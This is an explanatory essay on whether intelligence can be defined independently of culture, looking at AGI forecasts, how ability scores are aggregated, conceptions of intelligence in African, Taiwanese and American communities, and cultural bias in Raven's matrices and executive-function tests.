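# Whether human-level intelligence can be defined independently of culture, and what follows for predicting when machines surpass people

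## What does a claim that machines will surpass human intelligence by a given date assert?

In everyday use, intelligence means a group of mental abilities that includes reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested people for it since the early 1900s, and computer scientists have tried to give it to machines since about 1950. As machines improved, researchers and company heads began predicting the year machines would overtake people. A surpassing claim is a claim that machines exceed human intelligence or will exceed it by a given date.

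Some recent claims of this kind come from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI might be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and that by 2030 or 2031 it would probably be "smarter than all of humanity collectively". In September, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported a different wording from Musk, that AI could outperform humans across all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. Beating any single person, beating everybody together and leading in every field are different feats, and a machine could manage one of them years before another, so the different dates need not mean that Musk revised his forecast.

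To say that a machine is more intelligent than a person, one needs a scale that can measure both. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a scale exists. Some think it does, either in a general factor that shows up in people's test scores or in a mathematical definition. Others think that each culture decides what intelligence is, so any date for machines surpassing people depends on whose standard is used.

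### Four choices inside one sentence

Even after 2030, nobody could check the claim that "machines will be smarter than people by 2030" without first making four choices.

Anyone who makes such a claim has to say which tasks count, and how much time, which tools and what cost are allowed. Proving a theorem probably counts, but it is less clear whether comforting a frightened child or finding the leak in an old house does. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that even a careful-sounding phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side is allowed.

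The performances also need weights. Suppose a test covers two things, proving theorems and settling quarrels, each marked out of 100. A machine gets 90 and 40, and a person gets 60 and 70. If theorems carry a share *w* of the total, the machine's score is 40 + 50*w* and the person's is 70 − 10*w*. The machine leads only when *w* is above one half, so changing the weights can change which of them is ahead even if neither performs any differently.

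The next choice is the comparison group, which even specialists set very differently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the median person for one milestone. For a higher one, superintelligence, it requires a system to reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. It also restricts those experts to the technology of 2010, because people with better schooling and better tools can do more, which changes the human standard. At the extreme, people could match any machine by building and using it.

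Last comes a rule that turns a pile of results into the verdict "surpassed". Must the machine win on average, on most tasks, or on all of them? Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much hangs on this. He took ten ability scores that other researchers had published for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on a scale where 100% in everything means human-level general ability. All ten abilities had equal weight throughout, and Fourati varied only the way of averaging:

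| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores, take the tenth root) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (punishes weak spots harder still) | 0% | 0% |

Even the 16% depends partly on how Fourati's formula handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make the whole product zero, so the formula replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A replacement a hundred times larger, though still tiny, would have raised the 16% to about 25%. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 under every rule in the table, so the choice of rule doesn't reverse the direction of progress, but the remaining distance to human level can't be determined without choosing one.

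Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes most of these choices into the notation. In his scheme nobody may say that a system *A* is generally intelligent and stop there. The full statement is AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*), where *T* is a family of tasks, μ says how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance and *B* is the budget of computing, time and tools. The system's overall score is its expected performance on a task drawn from μ:

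G(*A*) = E<sub>τ∼μ</sub>[Π(τ, *A*; *B*)]

Here μ, the distribution of tasks, corresponds to the weights. Majumdar concludes that a claim of general intelligence without these details is undefined rather than false. That conclusion follows partly from his starting assumption that general intelligence is relative to a distribution of tasks. A reader who believes that one distribution is correct can accept all of the mathematics and use it as μ.

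### Whether the choices have a correct setting

For someone who cares only about mild winters, Lisbon is a better city than Oslo, and temperature records can confirm it. For someone who cares only about wages, Oslo is better, and that is equally a matter of fact. Neither person is mistaken or merely voicing a feeling. But they cannot set aside both standards and still ask which city is better, unless there is a correct standard for cities. Many people think there is a correct standard for intelligence, though hardly anyone thinks there is one for cities.

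Universalism about intelligence is the view that some standard of intelligence holds for every culture, and perhaps for every kind of mind. On this view, a community can be wrong about which performances show intelligence and how much each should count. Relativism is the view that what counts as intelligence, or as more of it, depends on the standards of a culture or tradition. A relativist can still call a comparison true or false once a standard is specified.

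The two camps mostly disagree about which performances count and how to weight them, but both must also choose the comparison group and the rule. Temperature is objective, yet "hotter than Spain" means little until someone names a place and a day. Similarly, for a predicted surpassing date to have a clear meaning, even a universalist must say whether the machine has to beat the median adult or the best specialist.

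Intermediate positions are common among psychologists. Sternberg and Karami (2021), in *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, describe a radical relativism, associated with the psychologist John Berry, on which each culture invents its own conception of intelligence and then treats it as what intelligence is. They contrast this with the theory of Howard Gardner, who proposed a fixed set of separate intelligences that is the same everywhere, though the importance of each can differ. Musical intelligence might matter a lot in one society and not at all in another. Gardner would then be a universalist about which performances count as intelligent, but close to a relativist about how much weight each one gets.

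Sternberg and Karami themselves hold that the purpose of intelligence, adaptation to one's surroundings, is universal, while what counts as adapting varies with place and time. They add that neither of the main camps can refute the other, because each works from a different metaphor of the mind. Psychologists may be able to continue their research without settling the dispute, but a forecaster needs a standard before there is anything to forecast. The claim that neither camp can refute the other also seems too quick, since some of the camps' claims can be tested, for instance whether the same abilities correlate in every population.

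### g, AGI and HLMI

The best-known candidate for a universal standard, the general factor or *g*, comes from that evidence. Charles Spearman, an early intelligence researcher, noticed that children who got good grades in one school subject tended to do well in others. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, later researchers have repeatedly found the same positive correlations across cultures and populations. *g* is the statistical factor that summarises this pattern, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

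The nature of *g* is unsettled. It might be a real property of people that raises all their scores together. Or it might be a summary calculated from the scores, like a cost-of-living index, which is useful and well defined but doesn't cause prices to rise. The psychologist N. J. Mackintosh, quoted in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, cautiously said that *g* reflects only the fact that the scores correlate, and that psychologists have little idea why they do. The difference matters for universalism because a common cause could be the same in every culture, whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas an index depends on which tests someone chose to include.

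People who build AI also speak of "general" intelligence, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that they have argued about it largely without reference to the psychologists' work. Their term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. The exact definition is disputed, which is one reason some company leaders could say in 2026 that AGI had arrived while others disagreed. Genewein and colleagues define it as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), the source of the scores that Fourati reworked, sets the line at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The AI researcher François Chollet looks instead at how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Aguilera Briones remarks that definitions like these measure different quantities, rather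 than giving rival estimates of the same one.

A claim that machines will surpass human intelligence by a given date concerns human level, meaning how well a chosen group of people performs chosen tasks. It does not require machines to think the way people do. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reserves "human-like" for how a machine thinks and "human-level" for what its thinking achieves.

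Surveys that ask AI experts when machines will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) define the term differently. In one version, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes from Müller and Bostrom, HLMI can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the version that Aguilera Briones cites, unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is a much harder test because it covers every task and requires machines to outperform workers rather than match them. Both versions are about work, so a relativist could accept either as a forecast about jobs without granting that it concerns intelligence.

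### Through the word, the test or the ability

People who say that intelligence is cultural can mean at least three things. The first is that communities differ in what they call intelligent. Sternberg and Grigorenko (2004), in *Intelligence and culture*, write that behaviour considered intelligent in one culture may be considered unintelligent in another. The second is that intelligence tests depend on culture. Puzzles in which a person completes a grid of shapes need no words and were long considered culture-fair, but *Measuring intercultural competence* notes that visual habits, the reading of symbols and familiarity with tests differ across cultures. The third is that upbringing and schooling develop the ability itself in some directions more than in others.

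Culture can affect an ability, the test for it, or the meaning of the word for it, and swimming shows that each can vary separately. If two villages mean the same thing by "good swimmer" and trust the same stopwatch, the village on the coast will still have the better swimmers, because culture has shaped the ability. If both villages swim equally well but race in a heated indoor pool that only one of them has ever seen, the test is unfair. If they swim equally well and race on fair terms, they can still mean different things by "good swimmer", with one village praising speed and the other praising whoever can bring a drowning child back to shore.

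None of this amounts to relativism by itself. An ability that depends on upbringing can still be the same ability everywhere, as muscular strength is. Calling a test biased even leans towards universalism, since a test can be unfair to someone only if there is a right answer that it misses. And communities that use a word differently may just be labelling different things, as when two different games are both called football. A relativist must also claim that no further standard makes some communities right and others wrong.

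*Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* (Oppong, 2020) sets out four models from Robert Sternberg, which differ on whether intelligence is the same thing across cultures and whether the same test can measure it. In one model, both the intelligence and the test are the same, and in another, both differ. In a third, which Sternberg preferred, the dimensions of intelligence are the same everywhere but each culture needs its own tests. In the fourth, conceptions of intelligence differ but the same test is used anyway. None of the models covers the development of abilities separately, but Oppong expects societies to promote and train the abilities they value. If so, what a society means by "intelligence" and the abilities its members develop will tend to vary together in practice, although either could vary without the other.

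Each of the three affects a different part of a claim that machines will surpass people. Differences in what people mean by "intelligence" affect which performances count and how much. A flawed test doesn't change those decisions, but it makes the evidence unreliable. Differences in developed ability matter when choosing the comparison group, because a population with twelve years of schooling sets a different standard from one with two.

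### Relativity, many dimensions and vagueness

Two other claims are often mistaken for relativism. The first is that intelligence has many dimensions. It probably does, but a box has three, and there is one correct way to combine them into a volume in every country. When there are several dimensions, people can disagree about how to weight them, but that doesn't show that all weights are equally good. Sometimes the weights don't affect the ranking. If the machine in the earlier example had scored 90 for theorems and 75 for quarrels, against the person's 60 and 70, it would have ranked higher under any positive weights because it led on both dimensions, which is called dominance. Relativism also doesn't require many dimensions. Two communities might judge intelligence only by speed of response, with one treating quick answers as a sign of intelligence and the other treating them as a sign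 of foolishness.

The other claim is that the word "intelligence" is vague. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* traces the trouble with defining it to ordinary language, where the word never had a settled meaning. Strictly speaking, a word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest, yet people who measure two heights will agree on which is greater. An examination can have the opposite problem, with an exact pass mark but a syllabus that another country would consider irrelevant.

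The two affect a date differently. A growing child crosses the blurred border of "tall" over a year or two, and vagueness about intelligence would likewise blur the date when machines surpass people without moving it far, at least while machines improve quickly. Genewein and colleagues rely on something like this when they decline to fix an exact threshold for AGI. They treat intelligence as a continuum on which systems rank by average performance over a vast range of tasks, so they don't need a sharp line. That is reasonable for anyone who accepts the continuum, but a person who weights the tasks differently may rank the systems in another order. If theorems get only a third of the marks in the original example, the machine trails the person by 57 to 67, however precisely anyone draws the line.

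## Do cultures differ in what they call intelligence?

Psychologists who want to know what a community means by intelligence usually ask its members. They call the answers implicit theories, the ideas about intelligence that people already use to judge one another. Explicit theories, such as theories of *g*, come from researchers who give people tasks and analyse the results.

Much of this research follows a method that Robert Sternberg and colleagues used in the United States. For *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), they asked people in a college library, outside a supermarket or waiting for a train to list behaviours typical of intelligence or of its absence. Experts on intelligence and laypeople then rated how well each behaviour fitted an ideally intelligent person. The laypeople's ratings fell into three clusters: practical problem-solving, verbal ability, and social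 competence, such as admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. The experts' ratings formed similar clusters.

The laypeople also described themselves and took an IQ test. Those whose self-descriptions came closer to the ideal of an intelligent person tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.5 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, found nearly the same correlation among 30 adults in New Haven using a different, nonverbal test. IQ tests therefore measure a good part of what these Americans meant by intelligence, but far from all of it, though self-descriptions are a rough measure. The 1985 study also had laypeople rate how typical 156 behaviours were of an ideally intelligent, wise or creative person. Ratings for intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.75, against 0.33 for intelligence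 and creativity, so the New Haven raters apparently expected an ideally intelligent person to be fairly wise too.

Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023), in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, asked 402 Americans aged 18 to 32 what being intelligent meant to them, and checked each written answer for a list of themes. Almost half the answers (49%) mentioned knowledge, 30% described intelligence as having several sides, and 29% mentioned mastery. Only 6% mentioned creativity. The list had no separate theme for social skill, so an answer that set emotional intelligence beside book learning was counted as many-sided. The results therefore don't show that young Americans have dropped the social part of intelligence.

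### Rieko and nzelu

Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, began by identifying four words from interviews with several dozen Luo children and adults in a Kenyan village. *Rieko* covers knowledge, skill and competence. *Luoro* covers respect, obedience, care for others and readiness to share. *Paro* is the thinking that goes into solving a problem or looking after someone, and *winjo* is understanding what people say or what is going on.

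A story from the study, which Oppong retells, shows how the words relate. A boy wakes to find no food in the house where his grandmother and siblings live. He cuts firewood, burns it into charcoal, sells it in town at a good profit and takes all the money home. He shows *paro* in noticing the problem, *winjo* in working out what to do, *rieko* in carrying it out successfully and *luoro* in his consideration for the family, though he would presumably still have shown *rieko* if he had kept the money.

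Other children, teachers and neighbours then rated 86 children on these qualities. The ratings formed two clusters, one cognitive and one social-emotional. Grigorenko and colleagues found that only *rieko* and the cognitive cluster correlated with the children's results on Western ability tests and their marks in English and mathematics.

Robert Serpell found a similar pairing among the Chewa of Zambia. He followed 46 children in a rural community for several years and interviewed 61 adults. The Chewa word nearest to intelligence, *nzelu*, includes both *chenjela*, sharpness or expertise, and *tumikila*, a cooperative sense of responsibility. Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of Serpell's book, recounts that when villagers ranked the local children for *nzelu*, they considered things like whether an adult could send the child to do a job. Yet when the children had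 become young adults, they ranked *ulemu*, respectfulness and compassion, above *nzelu*. This suggests reading these studies with some caution, because a community can value a virtue more highly than intelligence without considering it part of intelligence.

Noyau and Gbeto questioned 60 Ewe-speaking parents and teachers in Togo and identified three kinds of intelligence: one for passing exams, one for practical jobs such as making a fire, and one for behaving well among other people.

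Oppong searched for field studies, published after 1990, that let Africans define intelligence in their own terms. Of 4,704 search results, only the Luo, Chewa and Ewe studies qualified. He concluded that an African conception of intelligence consists of cognitive competence, wisdom and socio-emotional competence, and called this model preliminary. Two rural communities and the area around one city can't represent a continent, but other work has reported similar views. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, a review of the field, report that the Baoule of Ivory Coast see service to the family and politeness to elders as key to intelligence. Simatende (2013), in *The Concept of Intelligence Among the Lozi People of Zambia's Western Province*, found that Lozi ideas of intelligence emphasized social responsibility more than the tests used in Zambian schools did. These findings come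 from too many separate communities for the emphasis on social duty to be one researcher's misunderstanding.

### Speed and modesty

Speed is the usual example of cultures directly disagreeing about intelligence. In work published in 1974, the psychologist Mallory Wober asked people in Uganda to rate *obugezi*, the Ganda word closest to intelligence, on scales between opposites such as slow and fast. Baganda villagers placed it nearer to slow, while Baganda schoolteachers in town placed it nearer to fast. Both groups were Baganda, so ethnic tradition alone can't explain the difference. Schooling or town life may have mattered more.

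The evidence is mixed on whether linking speed with intelligence is mainly Western. Sternberg and Kaufman describe speed as a Western emphasis that many other cultures don't share and may even distrust. But they also cite a comparison in which Malay students valued speed, along with practical skill and creativity, while Australian students stressed academic skills and adapting to new events. The Lozi people whom Simatende interviewed also counted quickness in grasping ideas as part of intelligence.

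Differences also appear within one American city. In San Jose, California, Okagaki and Sternberg asked parents from several ethnic groups to describe an intelligent schoolchild. Later accounts agree that white American parents emphasized cognitive skills more and Latino parents emphasized social skills more. The accounts disagree about the Asian parents, so that part of the result is weak evidence. Sternberg and Kaufman say these parents stressed cognitive skills heavily, whereas Chung (2009), in *Taiwanese-Chinese Immigrants' Conceptions of Intelligence*, reports that the Cambodian, Filipino and Vietnamese immigrants rated motivation and social and practical school skills higher.

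For *Taiwanese Chinese People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Yang and Sternberg (1997) asked people in Taiwan to describe an intelligent person. People then rated the attributes either by how often an intelligent person shows them or by how important they are. The frequency ratings produced five factors, or groups of attributes that people rated similarly: general cognitive ability, skill with other people, self-knowledge, intellectual self-promotion and intellectual self-effacement. Chung sees Confucian roots in kindness and the enjoyment of learning, and Taoist roots in knowing when to assert oneself and when to draw back.

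The "general cognitive ability" in that list means that people who thought one mental skill typical of the intelligent tended to think the same of other mental skills. It is not *g*, because opinion surveys can't show whether people who have one of those skills are likely to have the others.

The lists also change with the method. Yang and Sternberg's importance ratings produced four factors instead of five, and self-effacement dropped out. A 1994 study of Chinese conceptions, described by Sternberg and Kaufman, found nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory, but no social factor. When Chung gave the Taiwanese questionnaire to Taiwanese immigrants in Canada, the frequency ratings produced seven factors, and people's answers were only weakly related to how strongly they identified with either culture. Since two studies of Chinese people can disagree this much, some of the difference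 between the Taiwanese and American results probably comes from method too.

### What recurs

Set side by side, the main studies look more alike than descriptions of any one of them suggest:

| Who answered | Knowing and thinking | Dealing with people | Also named |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laypeople | Practical problem solving, verbal ability | Social competence | – |
| Luo | *Rieko*, *paro* | *Luoro*, *winjo* | – |
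| Chewa | *Chenjela* | *Tumikila* | Wisdom |
| Ewe speakers | Intelligence for school | Intelligence for behaving well | Intelligence for practical jobs |
| Taiwanese (frequency ratings) | General cognitive ability | Interpersonal intelligence | Self-knowledge, self-promotion, self-effacement |

All of these groups include knowledge, understanding and problem solving in intelligence. Sternberg (2019), in *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective*, likewise finds that people around the world share some core views, including that verbal and nonverbal cognitive competence are important, and suggests that intelligence is both general and culturally specific. Coane and colleagues cite a Korean study that similarly concluded that cultures differ mostly in degree.

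The cultures still disagree about some of the traits grouped in the column on dealing with people. American social competence includes accepting others and showing an interest in the world at large, while *luoro* includes obedience. Politely correcting an elder might improve how a child is judged by the American list but hurt it by the Luo one.

Psychologists don't agree on what intelligence is either. In 1921 a journal asked experts to define it, and 14 replied. Lewis Terman defined it in terms of abstract thinking, and Rudolf Pintner in terms of adapting to new situations. Sternberg and Detterman (1986) put the question to two dozen experts in *What is intelligence?*. Sternberg and Kaufman note that learning and adaptation featured strongly both times, and that the later group added the ability to understand and control one's own thinking.

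### Choosing the word to translate

Before researchers could report what the Luo think about intelligence, they had to choose which Luo words to ask about. *Rieko* was a reasonable choice because Luo speakers apply it to people who know things and get things done, much as English speakers apply "intelligent". If a language had no word that overlapped with the English one, researchers could not identify its speakers' idea of intelligence, so they could not say that it differed from the English idea. Translating a foreign word as "intelligence" therefore assumes that the two concepts have something in common.

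A poor translation can also make cultures appear to differ when they don't. Sternberg and Kaufman report that in Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships. Zimbabweans may think of intelligence as a kind of prudence, or a researcher may have matched their word for prudence with the wrong English word. It would help to know what they call someone who is brilliant at arithmetic but reckless in everything else.

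English has its own words close in meaning to "intelligent", such as "clever", "sensible" and "wise". Oppong says that African languages have no exact equivalent of "intelligence", and cites the philosopher Kwame Gyekye's work on knowledge and wisdom among the Akan of Ghana. According to Gyekye, the Akan would not describe a person who cleverly deceives others as wise, however smart that person was. Most English speakers wouldn't call the deceiver wise either, but they would still say "intelligent". Part of the apparent difference between cultures therefore depends on which English word is used in the comparison. The New Haven ratings, which put intelligence and wisdom so close together, suggest that the difference is smaller than it appears.

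"Intelligence" is still a defensible translation of *nzelu*. Most of the pupils in Serpell's study who failed to get into secondary school blamed their own lack of *nzelu*, so they clearly applied the word to schoolwork.

For one word to translate another, the two only need to apply to many of the same people and deeds. Two communities whose words for intelligence overlap this much can still disagree about whether a brilliant, selfish child is more intelligent than a slower one whom everybody relies on. They disagree about how much weight to give quick thinking and reliability, which a dictionary can't resolve.

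### From the word to the trait

John Berry, the psychologist associated with radical relativism, wanted researchers to work out each culture's idea of mental competence from the inside, without assuming it matched their own. They could look for common elements afterwards. Sternberg's position is milder, since he treats adaptation to one's surroundings as the purpose of intelligence everywhere. His theory has three parts, and only the contextual part deals with which behaviours are intelligent for whom, and where (Sternberg, 1984).

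Sternberg and Kaufman illustrate the contextual view with a Kenyan village where most children probably carry parasites. The villagers believe that children who learn to treat themselves with herbal medicines have an advantage over those who don't. The same knowledge would be irrelevant in the West, and a test written in Connecticut would not measure it.

But this example doesn't quite support relativism. Sternberg and Kaufman add that perhaps only a small percentage of the hundreds of remedies work, so a child could master everything the village respects and be no healthier for it. If the standard is coping with one's surroundings, a community's opinion is evidence of what meets the standard, but the community can be wrong. In Sternberg's view, intelligent behaviour depends on circumstances, as the right clothing depends on the weather, and not on what the community accepts as intelligent.

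Universalists such as Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who treated intelligence as one global property, can reply that surveys of opinion are irrelevant, because a trait that appears in the correlations between people's test scores doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. People differed in blood pressure before anyone had a name for it, and two societies with opposite ideas of what a healthy body looks like can get the same reading. Rabbitt, in *Conceptions of Intelligence*, says that very few people share Jensen and Eysenck's view, but that doesn't make it wrong.

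The universalist is right that a common trait could lie behind a word that cultures use differently, but agreement on how to use the word isn't enough to show that the trait exists. Many languages have a word for lucky people, for example, and we don't conclude from this that some people have a trait that improves their dice rolls. The overlap between the lists is therefore weak evidence for *g*, and we need test data to find out whether the same *g* appears in every population.

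Even if it appears everywhere, people could still disagree about how much of intelligence it covers. In the Luo village, the Western tests correlated with *rieko*, a quality the villagers had already noticed and named, so the tests were measuring something familiar to them. The tests showed no such correlation with the other three qualities. A universalist can say that *rieko* is intelligence and *luoro* is good character. A Luo grandmother might answer that a boy who makes the charcoal and keeps the money is not what she means by an intelligent child, and a correlation can't prove her wrong, particularly if people use the word to praise as well as describe. A machine that outscored everybody on cognitive tests could reasonably be said to surpass people in something close to *rieko*. For her to call it more intelligent than her grandson, it would also have to show consideration for others,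 which those tests don't measure.

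## Can a test measure intelligence apart from schooling and culture?

In 1949 the psychologist Raymond Cattell published a test that he hoped would measure mental ability without measuring upbringing. He divided intelligence into a fluid part, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and a crystallized part, the knowledge and habits people build up at school and elsewhere. Questions about vocabulary or history draw on the crystallized part, so his Culture Fair Intelligence Test used mazes, rows of drawings to continue and other visual puzzles.

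John Raven had already tried something similar in 1936 with his Progressive Matrices, now probably the test researchers use most often to compare cultures. Each item is a pattern with a missing piece, which the test-taker picks from several options. In harder items the pattern is a grid of nine cells. The number of dots might rise from one to three along each row while the shape around them changes from row to row, and the test-taker has to find both rules to fill the last cell.

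Psychologists long considered wordless puzzles culture-fair. Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, reviewed research on how people in different cultures see and use pictures, and concluded that this fairness cannot be assumed.

People who solve matrix puzzles usually start at the top left, compare neighbouring cells along the row and then move down, as if reading English. Readers of Hebrew or Arabic tend to scan pictures from the right, and people who can't read may have neither habit. Having a name for a shape makes it easier to remember, but the Himba language of Namibia had no words for circle, square or triangle when researchers studied it. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, describe positions by fixed directions such as uphill and downhill instead of left and right, so turning the test booklet round changes how they would describe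 the same puzzle. This habit also gives them the unusual ability to point very accurately, from a closed, windowless room, towards a place hundreds of kilometres away. Test designers who spoke Tzeltal might have considered this skill a basic part of intelligence.

Gonthier's review shows many ways in which culture could affect a test score, but not how much each one lowers it. Some of the older studies it covers give an idea of the overall effect. In Uganda, students handled verbal tests much as English students did, but had great difficulty copying a pattern with coloured blocks. In Ghana, teenagers came fairly close to an English group on Raven's matrices, but only after a lot of practice with the test. Removing words from a test therefore doesn't eliminate the influence of culture, and sometimes increases it.

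Some writers have nevertheless treated score gaps on Raven's matrices as evidence that certain ethnic groups are genetically less intelligent. Gonthier argues that average scores can't support any clear conclusion of this kind, because the groups also differ in culture. Some of the data were also poor. In one well-known set of national averages, the estimate for Equatorial Guinea came from scores at a school for handicapped and brain-damaged children in Spain.

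### Rising scores and years of school

Scores on intelligence tests have risen by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Testers set the average IQ at 100, so at that rate a person who was average fifty years ago would score about 85 by today's standards, below roughly five people in six. A population's genes don't change that much in two generations, so the cause must be mostly how people live, perhaps longer schooling, better food or more practice with puzzles.

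The rise shows that the tests don't measure something fixed at birth, but it doesn't refute universalism. People have also grown taller over the past century, and a ruler still measures height the same way everywhere. It is harder to tell whether a given Raven's score, like a given height, means the same thing for people with different lives.

In India, the children's version of Raven's test apparently doesn't measure intelligence apart from schooling and culture. Its official Indian norms, which testers use to compare a child with others of the same age, come from 338 private-school children, 94% of whose parents had a diploma or a degree. Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026), in *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, applied these norms to 1,752 government-school pupils in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna, and 78.5% scored in the bottom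 tenth. About two thirds of Indian pupils attend government schools, so if the pupils in the study are typical, the norms would place around half of all Indian pupils in the bottom tenth, which norms that represented the whole country could not do.

Vogelzang and colleagues calculated new norms from their own sample, so a teacher can now see how a pupil compares with other government-school pupils. But the new norms change only the comparison group, so they can't show whether a private-school pupil with a higher raw score reasons better or has simply seen more puzzles.

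Test scores are also connected with schooling among adults. Wray, Kowalski and colleagues (2020), in *Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling*, tested about 3,900 people in Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa, who had completed an average of 5, 11 and 12 grades of school respectively. The Guatemalans took only the first three of the five sections of Raven's test, because earlier work had shown that few of them got any further. This difference doesn't prove that schooling raises scores, because the Guatemalans were also older, and people who find such puzzles easy may stay at school longer.

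### Cards, wire and lists of words

In a study published in 1967, John Gay and Michael Cole gave unschooled Kpelle adults in Liberia cards printed with shapes that differed in form, colour and number. They asked each person to sort the cards by one of these features, then by another, then by the third. Everybody understood the task and made a first sort. But 35% made no second sort, even with unlimited time and explanations, and 84% made no third.

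Children in industrial countries can usually re-sort cards like this by age five. The Kpelle farmers managed well in their own society, so they clearly did not have the minds of four-year-olds. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) offers the more plausible explanation that nothing in the farmers' lives had ever required them to re-sort things by an arbitrary rule.

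Robert Serpell, who studied the Chewa idea of *nzelu*, had Zambian and English children copy patterns in different materials, and which group did better depended on the material. Zambian children often make models out of pliable wire, and those in the study copied patterns much better in wire than with a pencil. In wire, they also did substantially better than the English children. Testing with only pencils or only wire would have underestimated one of the groups. Using both seems fairer, but the result then depends on how many of the tasks use wire.

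Kroupin and colleagues looked for the same problem in tests of executive function, the psychologists' term for mental control such as keeping information in mind, holding back a habitual response and switching between rules. Executive function is a good candidate for a universal ability, because people everywhere have to control their attention. It is also close to what Raven's matrices measure. In the three countries that Wray and colleagues studied, scores on the two correlated at between 0.49 and 0.58.

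The study compared four groups of children: 76 from Britain, 73 Tsimane from Bolivia, and two groups from the Kunene region on the border of Namibia and Angola. The Tsimane children went to school but usually shared no language with their teachers. In Kunene, 70 of the children attended good schools and 64 had no schooling. Both Kunene groups belonged to the same closely related peoples, so comparing them comes nearest to isolating the effect of school.

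The children did five tasks. In the first, they sorted cards by one feature, such as colour, then had to switch to another, such as shape. In a hand game, they copied the experimenter's fist or open palm, then had to make the opposite gesture for 15 turns. They also named as many things of one kind, such as animals, as they could in two minutes. In the last two tasks, they repeated lists of words, in the order they had heard them for one task and backwards for the other.

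| | British | Kunene, schooled | Tsimane | Kunene, unschooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-tens who didn't switch rules when sorting cards | 0% | 2% (1 of 41) | 19% (6 of 31) | 35% (7 of 20) |
| Opposite gestures, compared with British children | – | 1.6 fewer | 1.8 fewer | 3.1 fewer |
| Things named, compared with British children | – | 13 fewer | 15 fewer | 15 fewer |
| Words repeated in order, compared with British children | – | 1.2 fewer | 0.9 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
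| Repeated at least two words backwards | 100% | 91% | 50% | 22% |

The comparisons with British children account for age and sex. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether 22% of the unschooled children managed the backward task or failed it, but only the first reading fits the later statement that most children without good schooling couldn't do it.

School made the clearest difference to switching rules and reversing lists. In naming things, the schooled and unschooled Kunene children hardly differed, and both were far behind the British children. Kroupin and colleagues point out that the British children may know more words for the chosen categories. On the forward lists, 27 of the 76 British children remembered more than four words, compared with 7 of the other 207 children, although the British children were the youngest on average. People can hold only about four items in working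 memory without tricks such as silently rehearsing the list, and children may learn those tricks at school or from people who went there.

The children probably understood what the experimenters wanted, at least on four of the tasks. In every group, at least 90% passed a comprehension check for the card sort, and all or nearly all passed the checks for the hand game, the naming task and the forward lists. Kroupin and colleagues also doubt that hardship or genes could explain gaps this large. If the card sort measured general brain development, a third of the unschooled children over ten would be behind British five-year-olds, yet ten-year-olds in rural Kunene routinely look after livestock and younger siblings.

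The evidence that school itself is responsible is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody assigned the Kunene children to school at random, and families who send their children may differ from families who don't.

### What the children's scores measure

One response to such results is to make the tests more familiar. Kroupin and colleagues describe an imaginary Himba psychologist who considers herding a critical set of mental skills because a herder must watch the animals, the landscape and possible dangers all day. On a visit to Boston, she finds that children are very bad at herding live goats, so she designs a herding video game, and they do much better on it. The game is a fairer test of how well Boston children can herd, but it is still a test of herding. Redrawing a card-sorting test with local animals could likewise make it fairer without making it a test of a skill everyone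 needs.

Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the same data and found that the scores reflect more than schooling. Unschooled Kunene children improved with age on all five tasks, which schooling can't explain. Among the schooled Kunene and Tsimane children, those with higher task scores also tended to do better in mathematics and reading. Niebaum reports that 17 of 18 such associations were positive after controlling for years of schooling. But two of the 17 round to zero and only six of the 18 were statistically significant, so this second result is fairly weak.

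Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) accepted in their *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* that executive function could be both universal and culturally specific, but they interpreted the link with school marks differently. Arithmetic and card sorting both require people to apply arbitrary rules to arbitrary symbols, so a child who has learned to do this in one setting should do better in the other. They argued that a universal measure would need tasks whose demands researchers have shown to be common to human environments in general.

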